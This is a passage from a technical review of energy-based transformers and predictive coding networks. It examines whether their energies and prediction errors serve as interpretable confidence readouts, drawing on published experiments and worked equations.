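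These models improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer recipe as data, model size and other quantities increased. Using more steps and more candidates improved their language modelling by up to 29%, whereas an ordinary transformer cannot spend more passes on one word. In one comparison, an energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity than the transformer on its training corpus (33.43 against 31.36, where lower is better), but did better on three of four other datasets, including GSM8K (43.3 against 49.6). Energy-based models take more computation to train and use than ordinary transformers, and the largest one tested had 800 million parameters.

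Gladstone and colleagues say the energy reflects uncertainty. For easy words such as "the" and "but", the energy quickly fell to a low level, while for "fox" and "problem" it stayed high and had trouble converging. In a video, the energy was high while the scene was nearly empty, fell when a blue garment came into view, and rose again when the garment disappeared.

Nothing in the training guarantees this. The loss depends only on the final candidate, so only the energy's slope affects it. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the text to the energy would leave the steps, predictions and loss unchanged. Energies for different texts therefore have no common scale unless one happens to emerge. Before using the energy as a measure of confidence, one would have to compare it with the model's errors. Comparing two candidates for the same text is safer, because c(x) cancels.

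### NRGPT moves the tokens

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes an architecture called the Energy Transformer, in which each token moves like a particle under a single energy for the whole sequence. This suits filling gaps in an image but not predicting text from left to right, because later tokens would influence earlier ones, and blocking that influence breaks the guarantee that the energy falls.

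Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, instead give each token its own energy, which depends only on that token and the ones before it. A token starts as the current word and has to turn into the next one. If x is its state and g is the normalised state, the update is

x ← x − η ∂E/∂g, with E = E_attention + E_feedforward.

The matrix η sets the size and direction of the step. The attention energy has the same logarithmic form as the modern Hopfield network's energy, with earlier tokens in place of stored patterns. Following the slope of the two energies reproduces a transformer layer with some of its weights tied, so NRGPT is a looped transformer whose update comes from an energy.

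A token's energy can rise while earlier tokens are still moving, because they keep changing its energy landscape. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that, for a restricted choice of η, the energy falls once all earlier tokens have stopped. In a test with 30 iterations on nested arithmetic, every token ended with lower energy than it started with, but the energies fluctuated along the way. The restriction doesn't necessarily give the best models, and the proof no longer applies if training can choose η freely.

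On the arithmetic task, NRGPT needed about as many parameters as an ordinary looped transformer. It did worse on web text, where its validation loss at roughly 125 million parameters was 3.30, compared with 3.08 for the looped transformer and 2.93 for a standard one.

Dehmamy and colleagues list several possible advantages of an explicit energy, such as finding alternative answers in other minima, stopping early on easy problems, and adding terms that keep the model away from undesirable states. They leave these for future work. They also concede that while all tokens move in parallel, neither the change in energy nor the size of its gradient reliably shows when to stop.

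### When a wrong answer has the lowest energy

Ren and Liu's energy for a Sudoku grid counts the conflicts in it, so anyone can check it against the rules of the puzzle. An Energy-Based Transformer computes its energy with a transformer, which is as hard to interpret as any other. A low energy means that the network has learned to score the candidate well, but that score can be wrong.

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that solves puzzles by lowering a learned energy of its hidden state. The energy is a sum with one term per token. In mazes, where the task is to find a shortest path, the model learned negative terms for the cells on the path, so longer detours could have lower energies than shorter routes. If every path cell contributes −1, a detour of 40 cells has an energy of −40, which is lower than the −30 of a correct path of 30 cells.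 The researchers could see the cause because the architecture kept the terms separate, and they fixed the problem by forcing every term to be positive.

Lowering the energy can also make a good answer worse. In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026), lowering it reduced accuracy on logic problems from about 95% to about 56%. The part of the model that writes the answer was trained only on unmodified states, and the descent moved the state into regions not covered by that training. On arithmetic, the energy surface was flat, so the descent had no useful slope to follow.

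Training may also never compare the right answer with the wrong ones. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) trains the slope of the energy at each step, and notes that this doesn't guarantee that the correct answer has the lowest energy. The difference in energy between two basins depends on the slopes along a path between them, including over the ridge that separates them, and training may rarely cover that path. The paper therefore adds a loss that contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones.

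An experiment by Gladstone and colleagues supports this explanation. On text unlike the training data, extra steps improved perplexity by 7.2%, and choosing the candidate with the lowest energy raised the gain to 18.7%. They then trained a model without the noise that makes runs explore the energy landscape. Extra steps alone improved this model's perplexity by 17.2%, and choosing by energy as well gave no further benefit, with a gain of 17.0%. Descent can apparently work well even when the energies are useless for comparing answers.

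In Chen and colleagues' results on Sudoku-Extreme, the model solved 99.4% of puzzles in a single run and 99.9% when it kept the lowest-energy result of five runs. Choosing by energy was nearly as accurate as the best possible choice among the runs. Choosing the most settled run was less accurate because some runs settled at spurious minima.

This success depends on both the energy's gradient step and a loss that rewards the model for settling only on correct answers. In a version with 98.96% accuracy, replacing the gradient step with a directly learned update reduced accuracy to 60.05%. Keeping the energy but removing the loss reduced it to 45.32%. Sudoku training data includes the correct answer to every puzzle, so the model can learn to connect settling with being right. It is less clear what would teach a model this connection for open questions, where people disagree about the answer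 or don't know it.

Even when the score is reliable, its fall doesn't show which features of the state were responsible. The fall can be divided among the state's components. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the share of component i is about α(∂E/∂zᵢ)². This is never negative, so every component appears to have helped or done nothing. Single components also rarely have a clear meaning, so dividing the fall among them explains little about why the state changed. Finding the reasons would take the same probes, feature dictionaries and patching experiments as in any other network.

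### What an energy adds to the other tools

An energy function makes the behaviour near a settled answer simpler. For the update z ← z − α∇E(z), the Jacobian is I − αH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. H is symmetric, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all real and its spectral radius equals the most that one iteration can stretch a small deviation. Small deviations therefore can't spiral around a minimum or grow before they shrink, as they can in Hannagan's image classifier. If the steps are small enough, the state can't cycle either, because each step lowers the energy and a cycle would have to return it to its earlier value.

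The curvature of the energy also shows how quickly the network corrects a small disturbance to each part of an answer. With step size α, the Jacobian of the update has the eigenvalue 1 − αh in a direction with curvature h, and each iteration multiplies a disturbance in that direction by this eigenvalue. If the step size is 0.1, a curvature of 5 gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 and the disturbance fades quickly, while a curvature of 0.1 gives 0.99 and it fades slowly. These results don't hold for an NRGPT with a freely learned η, because such an η generally makes the Jacobian asymmetric.

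An energy function also shows the barriers between basins. Alswaidan and Varner stored 100 images of the handwritten digit 3 in a modern Hopfield network and added noise to each step. With β = 2,000, a single run stayed in one basin, whereas with β = 200 it crossed between basins. Because they had a formula for the energy, they could also show that the landscape has a single basin, and therefore no barriers, whenever βσ² is below 2, where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of stored patterns.

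A learned energy has no such formula, but one can still measure the energy along a path between two answers. The highest energy on that path is an upper limit on the barrier, since another path may have a lower peak. Measuring along a straight line between two states could therefore make a false answer look much more stable than it is.

For interpretation, the most useful property of an energy function is probably that it splits into separate terms, but whether it does depends on the architecture. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), an overview, describes models that learn the energy of one constraint at a time, for example that a row of a chessboard must hold exactly one queen. Minimising the sum of these energies over all the constraints solves the whole problem. If a run gets stuck, the terms that are still high should show which constraints the answer violates, provided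 the model has learned each constraint correctly.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) uses separate terms of the energy during the run. It extends the Hopfield energy to cells that can take several values, and its search uses each cell's local energy to decide which cells to update first. The search still needs randomness to escape local minima.

The terms in Chen and colleagues' model are harder to interpret, even though each token has its own. Attention mixes information between tokens before the model computes the terms, so a high value at one Sudoku cell may reflect a mistake elsewhere.

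### Energy terms in a trained language model

Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it manipulates a model's internals to establish what causes what. By that standard, nobody appears to have published a mechanistic study of a trained Energy-Based Transformer or NRGPT.

The closest work comes from psycholinguistics. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, tested whether the energies in an NRGPT with six iterations predict how long people take to read each word. They used the fact that the attention energy splits exactly into two parts. For one attention component, with scores in suitable units,

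E_attention = −(average attention score) − (attention entropy).

The average score measures how well the earlier tokens match the current token's query, and the entropy measures how widely attention spreads. The feedforward energy is a third term, and one can read each term separately.

One experiment compared 24 pairs of sentences containing phrases such as "the firemen that called the residents" and "the firemen that the residents called". People read "called" more slowly in the second kind. The model's surprisal, which measures how improbable it rates a word, doesn't differ between the two. The model's energy at the fifth iteration, however, was 55 units higher in the harder sentences. Poorer matches with earlier tokens added 50.6 units and the feedforward energy added 8.7, while the wider spread of attention lowered the total by 3.9. Without these separate terms, one might have attributed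 the increase to the wider spread of attention.

The result depends heavily on the iteration. At the sixth and last iteration, the energy no longer differed significantly between the two kinds of sentence. Higher energy at the fifth iteration went with slower reading in all three collections of reading times, but at the sixth it went with faster reading in two of them. Dotlačil and Takmaz chose these two iterations because they wanted energies close to convergence, but the energy levelled off at the fifth and then changed more sharply at the sixth. The model uses a learned η, so its energy may not be near a minimum at either iteration.

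The study also doesn't show that the model uses any of the three terms to choose its next word. To test that, researchers could change the attention scores at a single iteration and check whether the energy and the predicted word both change as expected. Activation patching may be easier to apply in an Energy-Based Transformer, because each energy evaluation is one pass through a transformer with distinct layers. Researchers could hold the candidate answer fixed and patch one layer at a time to find which layers make a wrong answer score well.

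## Prediction errors as a readout in predictive coding networks

The energy of a predictive coding network is the sum of squared prediction errors, with one term per layer. These errors drive both settling and learning.

### How the errors arise

Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, give the equations for the discriminative version, where predictions run from the input to the label. If hₗ is the activity of layer l, the layer below predicts it as μₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁). The prediction error is εₗ = hₗ − μₗ, and the energy is

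E = ½ Σₗ ‖εₗ‖².

During training, the activities between the fixed input and label descend this energy:

hₗ ← hₗ − γ(εₗ − Jₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁),

where γ is the step size and Jₗ₊₁ holds the derivatives of fₗ₊₁ with respect to hₗ. The first term moves the layer towards the value that the layer below predicted. The second moves it towards a value that would have predicted the layer above better. Afterwards, each layer's weights change to reduce its own error.

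In a network with one hidden unit h, an input of 1 and two weights equal to 1, a forward pass gives h = 1 and an output of 1. If the label is 3, the energy is ½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − h)², so the forward pass leaves an error of 2 at the output and an energy of 2. Settling moves h to 2, which leaves an error of 1 in each layer and lowers the energy to 1. The weights change only after settling. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls this principle prospective configuration, because the activity first takes on the pattern that learning should produce.

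At test time there is no label, and the forward pass makes every error zero, so the errors contain no information. To get a readout, one has to clamp the output to an answer.

### What a layer's error can show

With an answer clamped, the update rule stops only when εₗ = Jₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁, so each hidden layer's settled error is the error of the layer above, passed back through the weights as in backpropagation. Because the size of a layer's error depends on the weights above it, a large error isn't enough on its own to locate a mismatch between the input and the answer.

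If the run is too short, the errors are even less informative. The mismatch starts at the output and moves back one layer per update, shrinking by a factor of γ each time. Pinchetti and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers and eight settling steps, and found that the energy was still concentrated in the last layer at the end. The step sizes that gave good accuracy moved little of that energy to earlier layers. A large error at the output may only mean that the run ended before the error could spread.

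### Comparing the energies of candidate answers

A more promising readout uses the total energy. This method clamps the output to each candidate class in turn, lets the network settle, and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap to the second-lowest energy measures confidence. Since the energy includes every layer's error, it might reveal uncertainty that the output layer alone does not.

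In the one-unit network, clamping the output to y gives a settled energy of (y − 1)²/4. This depends only on the distance between y and the forward pass's output of 1, so the energy gives no new information.

Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, argues that much the same holds for trained image classifiers. Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's output scores, or logits, into probabilities. For an input x and class k, the argument gives the energy as approximately

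Eₖ(x) ≈ −log softmaxₖ(x) + Rₖ(x) + C(x).

C is the same for every class, so it cancels in the difference between two classes' energies. Training does not tie the residual R to whether the answer is right. The energy gap is therefore the softmax margin on a log scale plus something close to noise, so it should be a somewhat worse measure of confidence than softmax.

The derivation assumes that the energy includes a cross-entropy term at the output (the usual loss for classifiers), that the output stays clamped, and that the other activities barely move from their starting values. It also assumes that the prediction made from a clamped class depends only on the class and the trained weights, and that this prediction is close to the network's actual activity when the clamped class is correct and far from it otherwise.

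The predictions in Cacioli's network run from the label towards the image, although Cacioli describes it as a standard discriminative network. A separate encoder, an ordinary stack of layers from image to label, sets the starting activities. In Pinchetti and colleagues' networks, the predictions run from image to label. If the output uses cross-entropy, the energy of class k in these networks reduces exactly to −log softmaxₖ before settling starts, because the forward pass makes all the hidden errors zero.

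### Where the class signal comes from

In Cacioli's network, the cross-entropy term compares the clamped output with the class that output is clamped to. The term can't supply the softmax value because it is the same for every class, about 1.46 with ten classes. Cacioli acknowledges this in the derivation and places the class signal one layer down, in the error between the encoder's activity and the prediction from the clamped class.

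That layer has 256 units, and a single linear map predicts it from the class. Each class therefore has one fixed template tₖ, and the error term is ‖z − tₖ‖²/512, where z is the encoder's activity for the image. Expanding the square gives

‖z‖²/512 − (tₖ · z)/256 + ‖tₖ‖²/512.

The first part is the same for all classes, and the rest is a linear function of z. The ordinary output scores are also linear functions of the same 256 numbers. So the two measures are different linear readouts of one layer, and training directly fitted only the ordinary scores to tell classes apart. The two measures are equivalent only if the templates match the output weights, and Cacioli concedes that the argument depends heavily on the assumption about the templates.

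The account of the residual is less convincing. Cacioli computes the residual as if the clamped class passed down through all the lower layers. But in the energy, each lower prediction is computed from the actual activity of the layer above, which hardly differs between classes if the activities barely change. Most of the energy measure's disadvantage probably comes from the templates.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

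Cacioli tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and scored each confidence measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Network | Energy gap | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, 25 passes through the data | 0.766 | 0.871 |
| Backpropagation, with prediction layers added afterwards | 0.767 | 0.777 |
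| Predictive coding with noise during settling | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| The same, with weight changes averaged over ten states | 0.754 | 0.831 |

Only these four conditions compare the energy measure with softmax, although the paper counts six and reports that the energy measure did worse in all of them. The fifth measured how far the activities moved. The sixth compared the softmax confidence of networks trained by predictive coding and by backpropagation, and there was no consistent difference.

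More training did not close the gap. In the first network, the gap was 0.155 after 5 passes, 0.066 after 10 and 0.105 after 25. Using the energy measure to choose answers also gave lower accuracy, 69.9% against 78.2%. Adding noise at test time never helped, and strong noise reduced accuracy to 29%. The gap was smallest in the network trained by backpropagation, where a separate training stage had fitted the prediction layers to the encoder's activities. One would expect this if the quality of the templates matters, although that network's encoder had also trained for only five passes.

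These results all come from a single random seed, a network of 2.1 million parameters and 1,280 test images. The two measures also gave different answers for some images, so their AUROCs may not measure performance on exactly the same task. A cleaner comparison would apply both measures to the same set of answers.

### Nearly feedforward, but not settled

Cacioli originally planned to test whether the way the errors change during settling could reveal the network's mistakes, but dropped the plan after finding that they barely changed. Over 13 steps, the activities changed by an average of 0.00016 per unit in the layer that moved least and 0.0021 in the layer that moved most. The energy fell from 25.09 to 25.07. As Cacioli ran it, this nominally iterative network is close to an ordinary feedforward one.

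The paper's figures suggest that the activities moved so little because the run was too short, not because the forward pass had already found the minimum. With a step size of 0.05 and a momentum of 0.5, 13 steps along a constant gradient move an activity by about 1.2 times the gradient. The measured gradients ranged from 0.00013 to 0.0017, which gives movements of 0.00016 to 0.0020, almost exactly what Cacioli measured. The gradient had therefore hardly weakened when the run stopped, long before the state settled.

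The gradients are small because this energy averages the squared errors within each layer, which divides the gradient by the number of units in the layer, between 256 and 8,192. At this rate, even the smallest hidden layer would probably need thousands of steps to settle. So the experiments test the energy shortly after the forward pass, and it remains open whether a fully settled energy would be a better measure of confidence. Comparing the gradient at the start and end of a run is an easy way to tell whether a network has settled or barely started.

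### Ten seeds and a different loss

In a follow-up, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), Cacioli repeated the comparison with ten seeds and an analysis plan filed in advance. Cacioli also added a network trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and a bidirectional network, in which predictions run both ways.

| Training | Energy gap (AUROC) | Softmax (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with cross-entropy | 0.760 | 0.842 |
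| Standard, with squared error | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| Bidirectional | 0.832 | 0.824 |

The energy measure lost in all ten standard networks and won narrowly in all ten bidirectional ones. Better settling doesn't explain the wins, because activities in the bidirectional network moved only about 1.6 times as far as in the standard one, and the plan required a factor of ten before attributing a win to the dynamics. The predictions from label to image also contributed less than 1% of the energy, so the network was barely bidirectional in practice.

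Cacioli attributes much of the difference to the size of the output scores, which cross-entropy training makes about 15 times larger. Dividing the standard networks' scores by 15 removed two thirds of softmax's advantage, and Cacioli suggests that rescaled softmax may be a fairer baseline. But the rescaling narrowed the gap by lowering softmax's AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. The standard networks' softmax without rescaling was still the best measure in the study for catching wrong answers.

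### Networks that predict the image

Cacioli's argument doesn't cover bidirectional networks, generative networks (where predictions run only from label to image and no encoder sets the starting point), or networks whose activities change substantially during settling, as in prospective configuration. Neither of Cacioli's papers tested the last two kinds. Prospective configuration describes how a network learns when the label is present, so using it as a readout would still require clamping each candidate label.

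Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, compared the energies of such networks. The bidirectional energy adds up both kinds of error:

E = (a/2) Σₗ ‖xₗ − Wₗ₊₁ f(xₗ₊₁)‖² + (b/2) Σₗ ‖xₗ − Vₗ₋₁ f(xₗ₋₁)‖²,

where W holds the weights from label to image, V those from image to label, f is a fixed nonlinear function, and a and b set the balance.

In the XOR problem, two inputs are each 1 or −1 and the class depends on whether they are equal. The discriminative network had low energy across broad regions far from any example. The generative network had its energy minima at the average of each class. For XOR both averages are (0, 0), which isn't an example of either class. Adding the energies of the two separately trained networks kept both faults. The bidirectional network, which trains both sets of predictions on the same activities, had narrow minima around the four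 inputs.

The difference also showed in handwritten digits. Oliviers and colleagues clamped a label and adjusted random pixels until the energy was as low as for the best-fitting tenth of real test images. The bidirectional network produced recognisable digits. The two separate networks combined produced noisier, less well-formed digits, though the energy of these images also indicated an excellent fit. Generating images this way is a useful check on any energy readout, because it shows what kind of input has low energy for a given class.

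Energy can still be informative about ordinary images. Pinchetti and colleagues trained a discriminative network on handwritten digits and let it settle for 100 steps on images from other collections, such as clothing and letters. Energy separated these from the digits better than softmax did. This does not contradict Cacioli's results, because detecting unfamiliar kinds of images is a different task from detecting a network's mistakes. It also does not conflict with the broad low-energy regions that Oliviers and colleagues found, because their images came from a deliberate search for low energy rather than from existing collections.

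Settling is useful when part of the input is missing. Oliviers and colleagues clamped only the visible pixels and left the others free. The bidirectional network filled in the missing pixels and stayed accurate with up to 80% of them missing, while the discriminative network's accuracy dropped sharply beyond 50%. The filled-in pixels are easy to interpret because they form an image. The hidden layers produce no such image, and Oliviers and colleagues don't examine what the hidden units represent.

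### Circular networks, where settling returns

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* closes a short chain of layers into a loop, so that the last layer predicts the first. The input enters at the last layer, xₗₐₛₜ. The energy is zero only if every layer equals its prediction, and following the predictions once around the loop turns this condition into

xₗₐₛₜ = g(xₗₐₛₜ) + e(u),

where g is all the layers applied in turn and e(u) is the encoded input. This is the fixed point of a deep equilibrium model with the same layers. Unlike in a feedforward network, no single pass reaches it. If every layer is a contraction, the paper proves that the energy has no other minimum or resting point where the network could get stuck.

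Without this guarantee, the paper's larger models can represent more but may have several equilibria. Their iteration always starts from zero. In the standard Sudoku model, training keeps the loop's spectral radius near 1.25, and plain iteration oscillates between two states. Moving the last layer only halfway to its prediction removes the oscillation, much as partial steps do in monotone equilibrium models.

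Here the state moves a long way, but the errors are no longer useful as a readout because they are all zero at equilibrium, whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper therefore chooses among 1,024 relabelled versions of a Sudoku using the average log-probability of the most likely digits, an ordinary softmax measure. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 68.2% to 97.2%, within 0.2 points of the share solved by always picking a correct version when there was one.

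The time to a stable answer is more informative. A reference solver counted how many rounds of dependent deductions each puzzle needs, and this count had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the number of passes around the loop before the network's answer became correct and stayed correct. This is consistent with the network making the deductions one after another, although hard puzzles could take longer for other reasons. In a second model, which settles repeatedly and receives its previous answer each time, the correlation with the number of rounds of settling was only 0.32. This model solved 80% of the puzzles in the first round, which runs 600 solver steps, so counting rounds of settling misses most of the computation.

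The paper also reports on circular transformers with 8.7 million parameters trained to predict text. On WikiText-103, the median token reached its final prediction after 6 to 11 passes, compared with 3 or 4 on simple children's stories.

The errors become informative again if something pulls on the output. During training, a circular network settles freely, then settles again with a weak pull of strength β towards the correct label. The paper's equations imply that, for small β, the errors in this second state equal −βuᵀ, where u solves u = g′ + uJ, the equation behind attribution for equilibrium models. Here g′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the state, and J is the Jacobian of all the predictions together. If one replaced the loss with the score of a particular answer, each unit's error would show how strongly a small, lasting push on that unit would change the score. The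 paper uses these errors only to train the network, but they could also be used for attribution, which would require only a second round of settling.

### What is known about the units inside

Nobody appears to have published a circuit-level study of a predictive coding network, using feature dictionaries or patching experiments to trace an answer through its units. Research on these networks has concentrated on getting them to train at all. In Pinchetti and colleagues' tests, an 18-layer network reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with backpropagation, but at most about 70% with any of the predictive coding methods.

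The nearest work compares whole layers with brain recordings. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) built a stack of recurrent networks in which each level encodes its input and predicts what comes next. The levels learn from their prediction errors, but they don't settle by minimizing an energy function. The researchers measured how similar the networks' responses were to each pair of 515 photographs, then compared these similarities with those in the human visual cortex. Their main model matched the brain data at least as well as two conventional vision networks did in all seven regions examined. The layers that make predictions also accounted for some brain activity that the encoding layers did not.

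Two other versions subtract the prediction from the incoming signal, as classical predictive coding does. They resembled the brain less than the conventional networks did in 21 of 28 comparisons, mainly in higher visual areas. These comparisons measure whether two systems group images alike. They don't show which features a layer represents or how its errors change those features.
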